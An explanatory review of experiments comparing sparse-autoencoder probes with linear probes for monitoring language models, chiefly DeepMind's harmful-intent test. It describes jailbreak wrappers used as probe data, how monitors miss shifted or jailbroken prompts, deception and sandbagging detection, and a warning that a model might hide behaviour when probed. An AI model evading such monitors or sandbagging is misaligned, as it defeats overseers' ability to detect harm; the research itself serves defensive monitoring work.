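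Logistic regression has a single best solution for a given training set, so the training run matters less for it than for more elaborate probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points. Selecting the best by validation loss improved the test loss by a median of only 0.003, less than a tenth of the gap between the plain averaging probe and their best design. With few training examples, which examples are drawn matters more, so Tyagi and Heimersheim reshuffled their data ten times.

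Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which about 70% of an SAE's features did not reappear when the researchers retrained it on the same data with a different random start. A k-sparse probe depends heavily on which features the SAE learned, so another SAE trained the same way might give a different result. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about SAEs in general should train several and report the spread of results.

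The choice of datasets is usually the largest source of uncertainty. Fomin's out-of-distribution AUROC of 0.912, pooled over about 105,000 prompts, has a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.915. Yet the linear probe's accuracy on individual held-out datasets ranged from 43% to nearly 100%. The narrow interval reflects only the variation among prompts within the same 17 datasets, so it doesn't indicate performance on a new dataset. Intervals computed across datasets are better, but they tend to be too narrow because the training sets overlap. In Tsatsos's design, any two of the eight classifiers share six of their seven training groups, so their results aren't independent. Tsatsos relies instead on whether the four model families agree.

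### The ceiling problem

If a linear probe already scores almost perfectly out of distribution, the test can show that an SAE probe is worse or about equal, but it can hardly show that it is better. Against a linear probe with an OOD AUROC of 0.999, close to the score in the DeepMind experiment, an SAE probe can win by at most 0.001, while a respectable score of 0.95 would put it 0.049 behind.

With 500 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, a standard approximation puts the sampling error of an AUROC of 0.999 at about 0.001, equal to the largest possible improvement. A tie near the maximum score still shows that the linear probe needs no help on this task, which is useful in practice. But it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, or whether SAEs would help on tasks where linear probes fail.

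Two methods may differ more under a harder shift, with fewer training examples or on a stricter metric. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a linear direction, with average AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first detected 71% of harmful prompts and the second 80%.

The researcher should choose the harder prompts before seeing either classifier's scores. If the test keeps only the prompts that the linear probe gets wrong, almost any other classifier will look better, including one that makes just as many mistakes on different prompts.

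### Thresholds and base rates

Because AUROC ignores the threshold, it can stay fairly high on new data even when the scores have shifted and a threshold set beforehand no longer works. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, depending on the model, although the probes' AUROCs were between 0.67 and 0.84. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

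The detection rate at 1% false positives doesn't fully solve this, because researchers normally choose the threshold on the test set itself, which an operator facing unfamiliar prompts cannot do. A stricter test is to fix the threshold on validation data, apply it unchanged to the OOD prompts, and report both the false alarms and the misses. This also requires many harmless prompts, since 1% of 200 prompts is only two.

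AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, meaning how common harmful prompts are in real use, but the share of alarms that are real does. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless prompts. If the same traffic contains 100 harmful prompts and the classifier catches 90 of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Under these weights, an SAE probe could have a higher AUROC than a linear probe and still be the worse monitor if it raises more false alarms on ordinary prompts.

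### A checklist for published comparisons

- **Shift:** Do the test prompts come from different sources, and did the researchers remove duplicates and variants of training prompts?
- **Shortcuts:** Does a text-only classifier do much worse than the probes, and do some harmless prompts contain the same jailbreak wording as the harmful ones?
- **Selection:** Did anyone use test scores to pick the layer, the tokens, the SAE or the number of latents?
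- **Baseline:** Did the linear probe get equally careful tuning and a pooling rule that suits raw activations?
- **Headroom:** How far below 1.0 is the linear probe's OOD score?
- **Spread:** Does the result hold for several SAEs and for most of the datasets?
- **Threshold:** How many false alarms and misses does a threshold fixed in advance produce on the new prompts?

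## What did Google DeepMind find when it tested harmful intent?

In DeepMind's experiment, a linear probe ranked unfamiliar prompts by harmful intent almost perfectly, and SAE probes generally did worse. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's interpretability team, posted the results on 26 March 2025 under the title *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The post contains informal notes on work that the team didn't think was suited to a paper.

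The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and wanted to know whether to continue. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting hidden aims in a model, they should already make some ordinary task easier. They wanted a task with an objective score that people outside the field cared about and where SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage. Either beating a strong baseline or coming close to it while working in a clearly different way would have counted in the SAE probe's favour.

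### The prompts

Smith and colleagues took their harmful training prompts from HarmBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca. The out-of-distribution set combined the harmful requests in AdvBench with an over-refusal benchmark of harmless prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse, and an internal set of chat training data.

They then wrapped some of the prompts in extra text. Jailbreaks disguised harmful requests, while rewordings made requests harmless without removing the alarming text.

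| Wrapper | Used in training | Held out for the OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (the prompt stays harmful) | An amoral character; a boastful genius; a role in a television show; a string of characters found by automated search | An evil character; a template from a well-known jailbreaker |
| Rewordings (the prompt becomes harmless) | Count the words in the text; ignore the text, which is one item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |

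The rewordings separate what a prompt mentions from what the user wants. Asking for a poison recipe is harmful, but asking how many words are in that request is harmless, because the model can answer without explaining anything about poison. A classifier that detects only dangerous topics will misclassify one of the two.

Including the wrapped prompts, the dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 OOD examples. When Smith and colleagues had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set to make the OOD test harder. They avoided long jailbreaks because collecting activations for them was slow.

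The OOD set was still closer to the training set than its name suggests. Its evil character is much like the amoral character in the training set, and both came from the same public collection. AdvBench also resembles HarmBench, and Fomin's later classifier did much worse on them when it had seen neither in training. Smith and colleagues describe adding jailbreaks only to harmful prompts, so a probe could rely on jailbreak wording instead of detecting harmful intent. These weaknesses make the linear probe's high score less impressive, but they matter less for the comparison because an SAE probe could use the same shortcuts.

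### Where the probes read the model

Smith and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, and layer 20 gave the most reliable results. They compared max-pooling over the prompt with reading a single token at a fixed position. Max-pooling was generally best, but reading the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well.

Bricken and colleagues' SAE classifiers beat raw activations on synthetic prompts about bioweapons only with max-pooling. Smith and colleagues suggest that their task differed because the model gathers information about a prompt's harmfulness at the closing marker, which leaves little to gain from searching the other tokens. Max-pooling can hurt a linear probe's performance, but the linear probe did so well here that any such effect must have been tiny.

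Google DeepMind built three kinds of SAE probe: one on a single latent, one on 2 to 50 latents, and a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. They chose the latents for the second kind either by the difference in averages or by L1 regression, with similar results.

### Retraining the SAEs on conversations

The first results for SAEs were disappointing, and the team suspected the SAEs' training data. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on the chat model's activations on general pretraining text, formatted as if a user had typed it. That data included none of the model's own conversations, so the SAEs might have lacked latents for concepts that matter mostly in chat.

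This suspicion had a precedent. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an earlier report on a small Qwen chat model, found that SAEs trained on web text could not express the model's refusal direction as a few interpretable latents. The remedy was to train a new SAE on chat data.

Smith and colleagues tried training new SAEs on chat data alone and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both helped by about the same amount, so they used the quicker method, fine-tuning, for the main experiments.

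Smith and colleagues also tried two changes to the fine-tuning. In some runs, they first reset a share of the latents to random values, in case every latent already represented some other concept. In others, they added the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data, sometimes repeating them many times. Neither change made a significant difference. The second result is more surprising, because training repeatedly on those prompts gave the SAE many opportunities to learn latents for them. But they warn that their setup may have been too noisy to reveal modest improvements.

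### The scores

The linear probe scored so high that the SAE probes could hardly have done better. The table lists its scores, then how much AUROC it lost when Smith and colleagues trained it on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations.

| | Training prompts | New prompts, same sources | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe's AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
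| Loss with a chat-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On prompts from the training sources, passing the activations through an SAE hardly changed the probe's performance. Out of distribution, the AUROC fell to about 0.951 with the original SAE and 0.960 with the tuned one. The linear probe on raw activations ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 pairs, compared with about 49 in 1,000 when it used the original SAE's reconstructions.

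The drop is too large to be chance, since the sampling error on an AUROC of 0.951 would be roughly 0.004 if about half of the OOD prompts were harmful. The evidence that chat-tuning improved the reconstruction is weaker, because the two SAEs differ by only 0.009 and many of the test prompts may be variants of the same request. On prompts from the training sources, the tuned SAE did very slightly worse than the original.

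Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. That is the most natural interpretation, but the way they trained the probe could also explain the results. They trained a new probe on the reconstructions, using only the training prompts, where almost any sensible direction scores close to 1.0. The probe may have learned a direction that works less well on other prompts, even though the reconstructions still contained a better one. Training a probe on reconstructions of some of the OOD prompts and testing it on the rest would help distinguish between these explanations.

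The best probe on a single latent did worse than the linear probe. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data significantly improved the single-latent result, which suggests that the tuned SAEs came closer to having one latent for harmful intent. The single-latent results are in plots, and the text gives few exact figures.

Probes on several sparse autoencoder latents did almost perfectly on new prompts from the training sources but transferred worse to the out-of-distribution set. This result most directly contradicted the team's prediction that sparse probes would generalise better.

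### How large was the gap?

Smith and colleagues describe the gap in stronger terms in their summary than in the body of the post.

| Probe | In the summary | In the body |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | "Much worse", and unable to fit the training set | Below the linear probe, though the best latent from a tuned SAE comes close on OOD prompts in some cases |
| Several latents, number needed | About 20 to fit the training set | 5 or more to close most of the gap |
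| Several latents, OOD | "Distinctly worse" | Worse transfer, but generally a small remaining gap |
| Reconstruction, OOD | "Significantly worse" | "Slightly worse" |

Most of these descriptions are compatible. Five latents may bring a probe close to the linear probe, while about 20 are needed to fit the training set properly. An AUROC of 0.96 is only slightly below 0.999 on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1.0, but it means about 40 times as many ranking errors. That gap is large for an operator screening millions of prompts, though a team deciding whether SAEs contain useful concepts could reasonably call it small.

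Smith and colleagues also write in the summary that fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. They presumably mean the probes on one or a few latents. They can't mean the reconstruction probes, whose OOD loss shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039.

The size of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe mattered to the team's conclusion. In an exchange that Marks copied into the comments on the post, Nanda wrote that he would have been happy with an SAE probe that was close but worse. He took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. But if the gap for probes on five or more latents was as small as the body of the post suggests, those probes arguably were close but worse. Whether the gap was large or small, their performance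 fell more than the linear probe's when the prompts changed.

### The question-mark latent

SAEs were most useful in this project before the main experiment began. Among the latents that best separated Alpaca from an early version of the HarmBench data, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Other formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, also revealed which dataset the prompt came from. The team standardised the formatting of both datasets to remove these cues.

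Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes, unless they had also read the data by hand. But linear probes can also reveal such cues, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed with a dataset of AI-written and human-written texts. One SAE latent separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.82, though it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop, and the human-written ones in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression probe, trained on the same task, over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its highest scores were also on punctuation.

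The SAE still has the advantage of separating several cues, because researchers can read the examples for each latent, while a linear probe combines all its cues into one score. Since the fault is in the data, the SAE also doesn't have to come from the model that the final classifier will monitor. A team could use the public SAEs for Gemma 2 to check a dataset before training a probe on a larger model that has no SAEs.

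Smith and colleagues point out that the linear probe would presumably also have learned the question-mark cue from the uncleaned data and generalised worse as a result. In that sense, some of the linear probe's success is due to SAEs, and they write that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs.

The cleaning probably helped the sparse probes too, and it may have helped them more. The question-mark latent was among the best at separating the early training data, so a sparse probe would probably have included it and had little true signal besides. Running both kinds of probe on the uncleaned data would show which gained more.

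### What else the team weighed

Smith and colleagues found the probing results disheartening but wrote that these would not have been enough to change their plans. They also considered several negative results from other groups:

- Kantamneni and colleagues, two of whose authors also worked on the DeepMind post, found no consistent advantage for SAE probes across 113 datasets.
- Farrell and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by fixing the values of related SAE latents, and existing methods worked better.
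- Wu and colleagues got poor results when they used SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

SAEs had some successes too, but Smith and colleagues thought most of those with a clear baseline were niche or contrived. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. This beat the alternatives when labelled examples were scarce. But regular expressions are a simple concept that an SAE probably learns easily, so the result is a poor guide to harder cases such as harmful intent. Smith's team saw more promise in using SAEs to audit models and to suggest hypotheses about labelled text.

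SAEs had also turned out to have faults, including feature absorption, where a latent for a general concept fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. For instance, a latent for violence might not fire on a stabbing because another latent covers stabbings. This could make a sparse probe less accurate if it selected the general latent but not the specific one.

In the exchange with Marks, Nanda gave the same three reasons for changing his mind: failed attempts at practical tasks, the growing list of faults in SAEs, and the difficulty of finding good uses for them. He added that the team disagreed about how much the OOD probing result should count, and that the result was more emotionally salient than the other evidence. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the experiment, wrote that SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

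### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, at least for a while. It planned instead to compare versions of a model to see what training had changed, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues speculated that interpretability researchers as a whole had over-invested in SAEs.

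The Google DeepMind team still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained failures, and they did not advise everyone to stop working on them. They said they might return to the subject if someone made progress on its core problems. They wanted SAE researchers to spend less effort on reconstructing activations more accurately with fewer active latents, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

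The decision looks reasonable if it rests on all of this evidence. The harmful-intent experiment alone would be weak support, since it covers one model, one concept and one collection of prompts. Smith and colleagues listed four possible reasons for the gap but could not say which was responsible, and not all of them would mean that SAEs are a dead end.

The team also concluded that linear probes need little compute and work very well. Nanda later told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". But the near-perfect score did not carry over to every practical setting. Kramár and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the March 2025 post, tested how well a linear probe that averages over tokens detects requests for cyberattacks. It missed 14% of short requests, 70% of similar requests with a jailbreak added, and 99% of requests placed in very long prompts.

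These are misses at a fixed threshold, so they are not directly comparable with an AUROC. Averaging also caused much of the problem. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with the highest value of a running average, the linear probe missed only 3% of the jailbroken attacks and 2% of the long ones, but it raised false alarms on 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The probe they selected for further tests, a nonlinear one that uses attention, missed 2% and 3% of these attacks, respectively, with far fewer false alarms. The DeepMind result is therefore good evidence that a linear probe can beat SAE probes on this kind of task, but weaker evidence that a simple linear probe is enough for a working monitor.

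### SAE work after the decision

In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs on how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The team said it had learned little from six months of this work about whether SAEs could make models interpretable. It had learned far more from tests on practical tasks, and gave its failed prediction about OOD probes as an example. It also acknowledged a counterexample, in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, though not on English text alone.

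By then, the Google DeepMind team saw SAEs mainly as a tool for discovery. Researchers had used them to find, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. The team recommended building a dataset when researchers can already state their question clearly. Whether a user has harmful intent is such a question, because people can write examples and train a probe on them.

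The same month, the Google DeepMind team released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a large new set of SAEs covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation in part of a model instead of reconstructing its activations. To produce the release, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team explained that fundamental SAE research was still a low priority but that it hoped others would find the tools useful.

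The new SAEs include several changes that the team had tried or praised in the March post. Every SAE trained on a pretrained model now has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. The training also uses the Matryoshka method, which makes smaller parts of the dictionary reconstruct activations on their own and reduces feature absorption.

In the March post, Smith and colleagues also added a penalty to discourage latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, which are often hard to interpret. The usual penalty counts active latents, so it is the same for two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens as for one that fires on 19% and another that fires on 1%. The added penalty is based on the square of each latent's frequency. The squares add up to 0.020 for the first pair and 0.036 for the second, so the pair with the very frequent latent is penalized more. This change removed most of the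 very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly less accurate, but they had not tested whether it improved probing.

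## Do other experiments find the same gap?

SAE probes also show no clear advantage on unfamiliar data in most other comparisons, but they do in a few. The experiments test different concepts, models and kinds of distribution shift, and some researchers designed the probe on raw activations better than others.

### An early advantage on bioweapons prompts

Five months before DeepMind's post, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that classifiers on SAE latents beat classifiers on raw activations on some unfamiliar prompts. They trained both as logistic regressions on synthetic prompts related to bioweapons, some harmful and some harmless. For one test, they translated another set of synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, which turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. On these prompts, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against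 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier, which means it scored the harmless prompt above the harmful one in 4% of pairs instead of 10%. The gap was smaller on the original versions of these prompts.

Spelling could also cause errors in the classifier on raw activations. Its label for a harmless question about the after-effects of pneumonia changed when the question was written in text-message shorthand, while the SAE classifier labelled the shorthand version correctly.

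On prompts written by people, raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than the latents of an SAE with a million entries, so the advantage did not extend to those prompts. This was also an out-of-distribution test, because all the training prompts were synthetic, and it was probably the one closest to real use.

The SAE classifiers' success depended heavily on how Bricken and colleagues set them up. With max-pooling, they came out ahead on every synthetic test set, but reading only the last token worked better on the human-written prompts. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which may let it overfit to synthetic text. Adding synthetic biology text to the SAE's training data also helped on every test set except the human-written one. The score of 0.96 came from an SAE trained on a "90% bio mix".

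Where the latents did worse than raw activations, Bricken and colleagues could close the gap by adding back the SAE's residual (its reconstruction error). They trained a logistic regression on the residual alone and gave its predicted probability to the SAE classifier as an extra input. This is a sensible fix for a working detector, but the combined classifier uses information from the whole activation, so its score is weak evidence about the latents alone.

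Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

### How much of the advantage comes from pooling?

Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations as well as the latents, which puts the raw activations at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used a random sample of 60 datasets to measure how much the choice of pooling matters.

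| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention over all tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Max-pooling made SAE probes look much better, but their win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7% once the baseline could also search the whole prompt. Each percentage is based on at most 60 datasets, so the drop amounts to only a handful of them. These tests also used fresh examples from the training sources, so they do not show that an attention probe would have matched the 0.96 on translated prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues allow that bioweapons prompts may be one of the rare cases where SAE probes win, but they could not check without Anthropic's data.

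Tillman and Mossing (2025), researchers at OpenAI, found a similar effect of pooling in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooling substantially improved the SAE probes but made the probes on raw activations worse. They therefore compared SAE probes on max-pooled latents with probes on raw activations at the last token, and the SAE probes generally did better on new examples.

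Sentiment was the exception. When there were few training examples, the max-pooled SAE probe fell behind, but an SAE probe that read only the last token did better. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the model gathers a review's sentiment at its last token, so the other tokens mostly add noise. If so, the max-pooled probe fell behind because of the pooling rather than the SAE.

Tillman and Mossing also tried replacing each latent with its pre-activation, the weighted sum that the encoder computes before it sets most latents to zero. Max-pooling the pre-activations worked about as well as max-pooling the latents, so the benefit seems to come mostly from taking maxima along the SAE's directions rather than from sparsity. They did not try an attention probe on raw activations, which might have narrowed the SAE probes' lead.

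### Do SAE probes improve a toolkit of other methods?

A practitioner who needs a classifier can try several methods and keep the best, so an SAE probe is useful if adding it to the options leads to a better final choice. Kantamneni and colleagues built their main comparison around this idea. For each dataset they trained five kinds of baseline, picked the one with the highest validation score, and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. The value of SAE probes on that dataset is

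gain = AUROC(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUROC(best of baselines),

where "best" refers to the validation data and both AUROCs to the test data. The gain can be negative, because a probe with a lucky validation score may do worse on the test.

With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected about this result under such easy conditions, but hoped that SAE probes would help when training data was scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. They tested training sets as small as two examples and class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, but found no meaningful average gain. SAE probes also did worse in a direct comparison when some of the training labels were wrong.

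The procedure puts SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because Kantamneni and colleagues added several SAE probes at once, and each extra probe raises the chance of selecting one that got a lucky validation score. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe still did worse on average.

The test on unfamiliar data used eight tasks, with 300 shifted examples each. Some tasks changed the language or spelling, and two used deliberately difficult versions of standard tests of grammar and logical inference. The linear probe generally did better than the sparse autoencoder probe.

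In one of the failures, a latent matched its description but did not transfer. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in French sentences after training on English ones. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, and a language model described it as responding to mentions of living rooms. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French, so it apparently detected the English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

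Kantamneni and colleagues tried pruning suspicious latents on three tasks where the SAE probe had transferred badly, but this did not solve the problem. Pruning raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, which was little compared with the original drops, and failed on the third. On the living-room task, the latent that transferred best was one that the pruning model had ranked last of eight, because its description was about laboratory equipment. This may be an accident of the test set, since the latent's AUROC in French was only 0.65, but a person reading the descriptions would also have discarded it.

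### When the language of the text changes

Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and for violence on English passages and tested them on passages in other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and longer conversations, for four tests in all. The SAE probes transferred worse than linear probes on raw activations in the two tests where the language changed. The difference between the methods was smaller when the format changed.

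By "worse" transfer, Tillman and Mossing mean lower scores on unfamiliar passages than a probe that does equally well on familiar ones. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.95 in English and 0.88 in other languages, while a linear probe with the same training data scores 0.92 and 0.88. Given enough extra data to reach 0.95 in English, the linear probe would probably score above 0.88 in the other languages, so it transfers better by this measure. The SAE probes at OpenAI started from higher scores on familiar text, so their worse transfer does not have to mean lower scores on unfamiliar text. The tests were also small, since the whole test set had 522 passages, 149 of them with harassment, and each transfer test used only part of it.

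Tillman and Mossing describe their finding of worse transfer for SAE classifiers as consistent with the Anthropic work, but Bricken and colleagues had reported better transfer. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Tillman and Mossing |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Harmful prompts about bioweapons | Harassment and violence |
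| Unfamiliar text | Translated or encoded versions of synthetic prompts | Non-English passages from a moderation dataset |
| Raw activations | Max-pooled, or last token | Last token |
| SAE training data | Extra biology text | General text and conversations, nothing specific to the task |
| Number of latents | Up to 1 million | About half a million |
| Measure | AUROC on the unfamiliar text | AUROC on the unfamiliar text, at equal AUROC on familiar text |

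The baseline is the first possible explanation. If the 0.90 at Anthropic came from max-pooled raw activations, a better probe might have narrowed or closed the gap. The type of unfamiliar text matters too. A translated prompt asks for the same thing as the original, so Anthropic's test changed little except the language. Passages originally written in another language may also differ in topic, slang and the kinds of insult they contain. Harassment probably depends more on local expressions than a question about pathogens does, and a latent tied to English insults would fail in the way the living-room latent did.

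A third experiment, which tested transfer between languages, gives mixed evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for toxic text on Gemma 2 in one language and tested them in another, using five languages. They measured F1, which combines the share of toxic texts a classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are toxic. When tested on Spanish, Russian or German, SAE classifiers trained in English had F1 scores 15% to 20% lower than those trained in the target language.

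The SAE classifiers used every latent, summed over the tokens and then rounded to 0 or 1. They reached the highest scores of any method, but their results varied more than those of a probe on raw activations, and a small selection of latents did better on average than the full set. The comparison also favoured SAEs because the probe on raw activations used only the last token. Rounding made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on their own datasets, so its benefit may depend on the task or on how the latents are pooled.

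### Asking the model about the text

The method that transferred best in Tillman and Mossing's experiments at OpenAI used a linear probe rather than an SAE. In this method, called prompted probing, they added a question after each passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained the probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Prompted probing did at least as well as an ordinary linear probe in all four tests of transfer, and it needed fewer training examples than the other methods. Their explanation is that the question leads the model to collect the relevant information at the last token, where a linear probe can easily read it. Max-pooling an SAE's latents also collects information from across the passage, but the pooling happens outside the model. Combining the two methods brought little further improvement.

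Prompted probing is more accurate but takes more computation. An ordinary probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, whereas prompted probing requires the model to process the passage again with the question attached. Placing the question at the end reduces the extra computation when there are many categories to check, because the model can process the passage once and then only the separate questions. Tillman and Mossing also warn that, in the future, a model trying to hide its behaviour might treat the question as a signal to do so.

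Prompted probing uses a linear probe on raw activations, so its success suggests that choosing better activations can help as much as finding better features. DeepMind did not include prompted probing in the comparison on harmful intent.

### Answerability and deception

Answerability, meaning whether the text given to the model contains enough information to answer a question, is a harder test because it is more abstract and has no characteristic vocabulary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for it on the chat version of Gemma 2, training them on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each SAE probe used a single latent at the last token. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the linear probe about 90%.

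Neither the latents nor the linear probe transferred reliably. Both did well on equations, where the unanswerable ones contain an undefined variable. On another set of short reading questions, a few latents matched the linear probe. A few also did well on questions about the age of a named actor, which the model can answer only if it knows the person, but the linear probe did badly there. The latents did badly on yes/no questions. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on the yes/no questions instead, nearly all the results got worse.

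The successful latents can be identified only after seeing the unfamiliar data, so they should not count in favor of SAEs. At an earlier layer of the model, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked well for the yes/no questions, the equations and the actors, but selecting latents on SQuAD did not pick them out. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. An SAE may therefore contain a suitable latent that the usual selection method cannot find.

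Deception is an abstract concept like harmful intent, and SAEs have also done little to help detect it. Apollo Research found that linear probes worked better. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) later compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on raw activations in Gemma 2 27B. On most datasets, SAE latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse. They improved some probes when the lies involved pressure to cause harm, but not consistently.

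Linear probes also have plenty of room for improvement in detecting deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B that used some of Apollo's data. A linear probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUROC of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the test domains did much better, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, and the original probe had learned the wrong direction.

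Yoo and Skapars found a partial remedy that does not use an SAE. They took the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most and had a language model describe each one from examples, then rate how well it was likely to carry over to other kinds of deception. Restricting a probe to the 19 highest-rated directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The result is tentative because they tried only one model and one training set, but it suggests that choosing a few interpretable directions can improve transfer, as the DeepMind team had hoped, even when the directions come from a much simpler method than an SAE.

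### From synthetic data to real data

The strongest result in favour of SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which reports on a filter for personal information in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The filter runs Llama-3.1-8B alongside the agent and classifies every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained its probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones, in English and Japanese. The SAE probes found a much larger share of the personal details in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

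The probes classify single tokens, so pooling cannot explain this result, but the type of classifier might. Goodfire used a random forest on the latents and XGBoost on the raw activations, both of which combine many decision trees. A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, which, like max-pooling, suits latents better than raw activations. Bricken and colleagues had found that single decision trees also worked better on latents than on raw activations, though worse than logistic regression.

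Goodfire also tried a random forest on raw activations, which gives both inputs the same type of classifier but does not remove this handicap. It tried logistic regression too, and says it kept the best-performing classifier for each input, but it does not state whether it compared the classifiers on synthetic or real messages. If it used synthetic messages, it may have picked a classifier for raw activations that fitted the synthetic style well but transferred badly to real messages.

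The attention probes are a better baseline because they take weighted sums of the activation's entries. They came closer to the SAE probes on real messages but still did worse, even after extensive tuning. One of them took SAE latents as input and also did worse than the random forest on latents, so some of the advantage came from the random forest rather than the SAE.

Goodfire sells interpretability research, so it has an interest in showing that SAEs work. Outsiders also cannot repeat a test on private messages. But Goodfire published results that count against its method. Probes on raw activations did better than SAE probes on English text alone. A smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when personal details had to be marked exactly, and beat them when a partial match was enough.

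Moving from synthetic to real text is unlikely to favour SAEs in general, because the same kind of move slightly favoured raw activations in Anthropic's experiment. Goodfire suggests that the Japanese text explains the SAE's advantage in its own experiment, since Llama-3.1-8B does not officially support Japanese. The SAE's training data did include Japanese.

SAEs also transferred better than raw activations in a study of images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests whether a detector can catch images that an attacker has subtly altered so that a model misdescribes them. The detector counts how many of 256 selected latents are active. In tests that moved between everyday and medical images, the version that combined several layers kept both precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of altered images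 caught) above 90% in most cases. The method that used raw activations fell from nearly perfect precision to about 70%.

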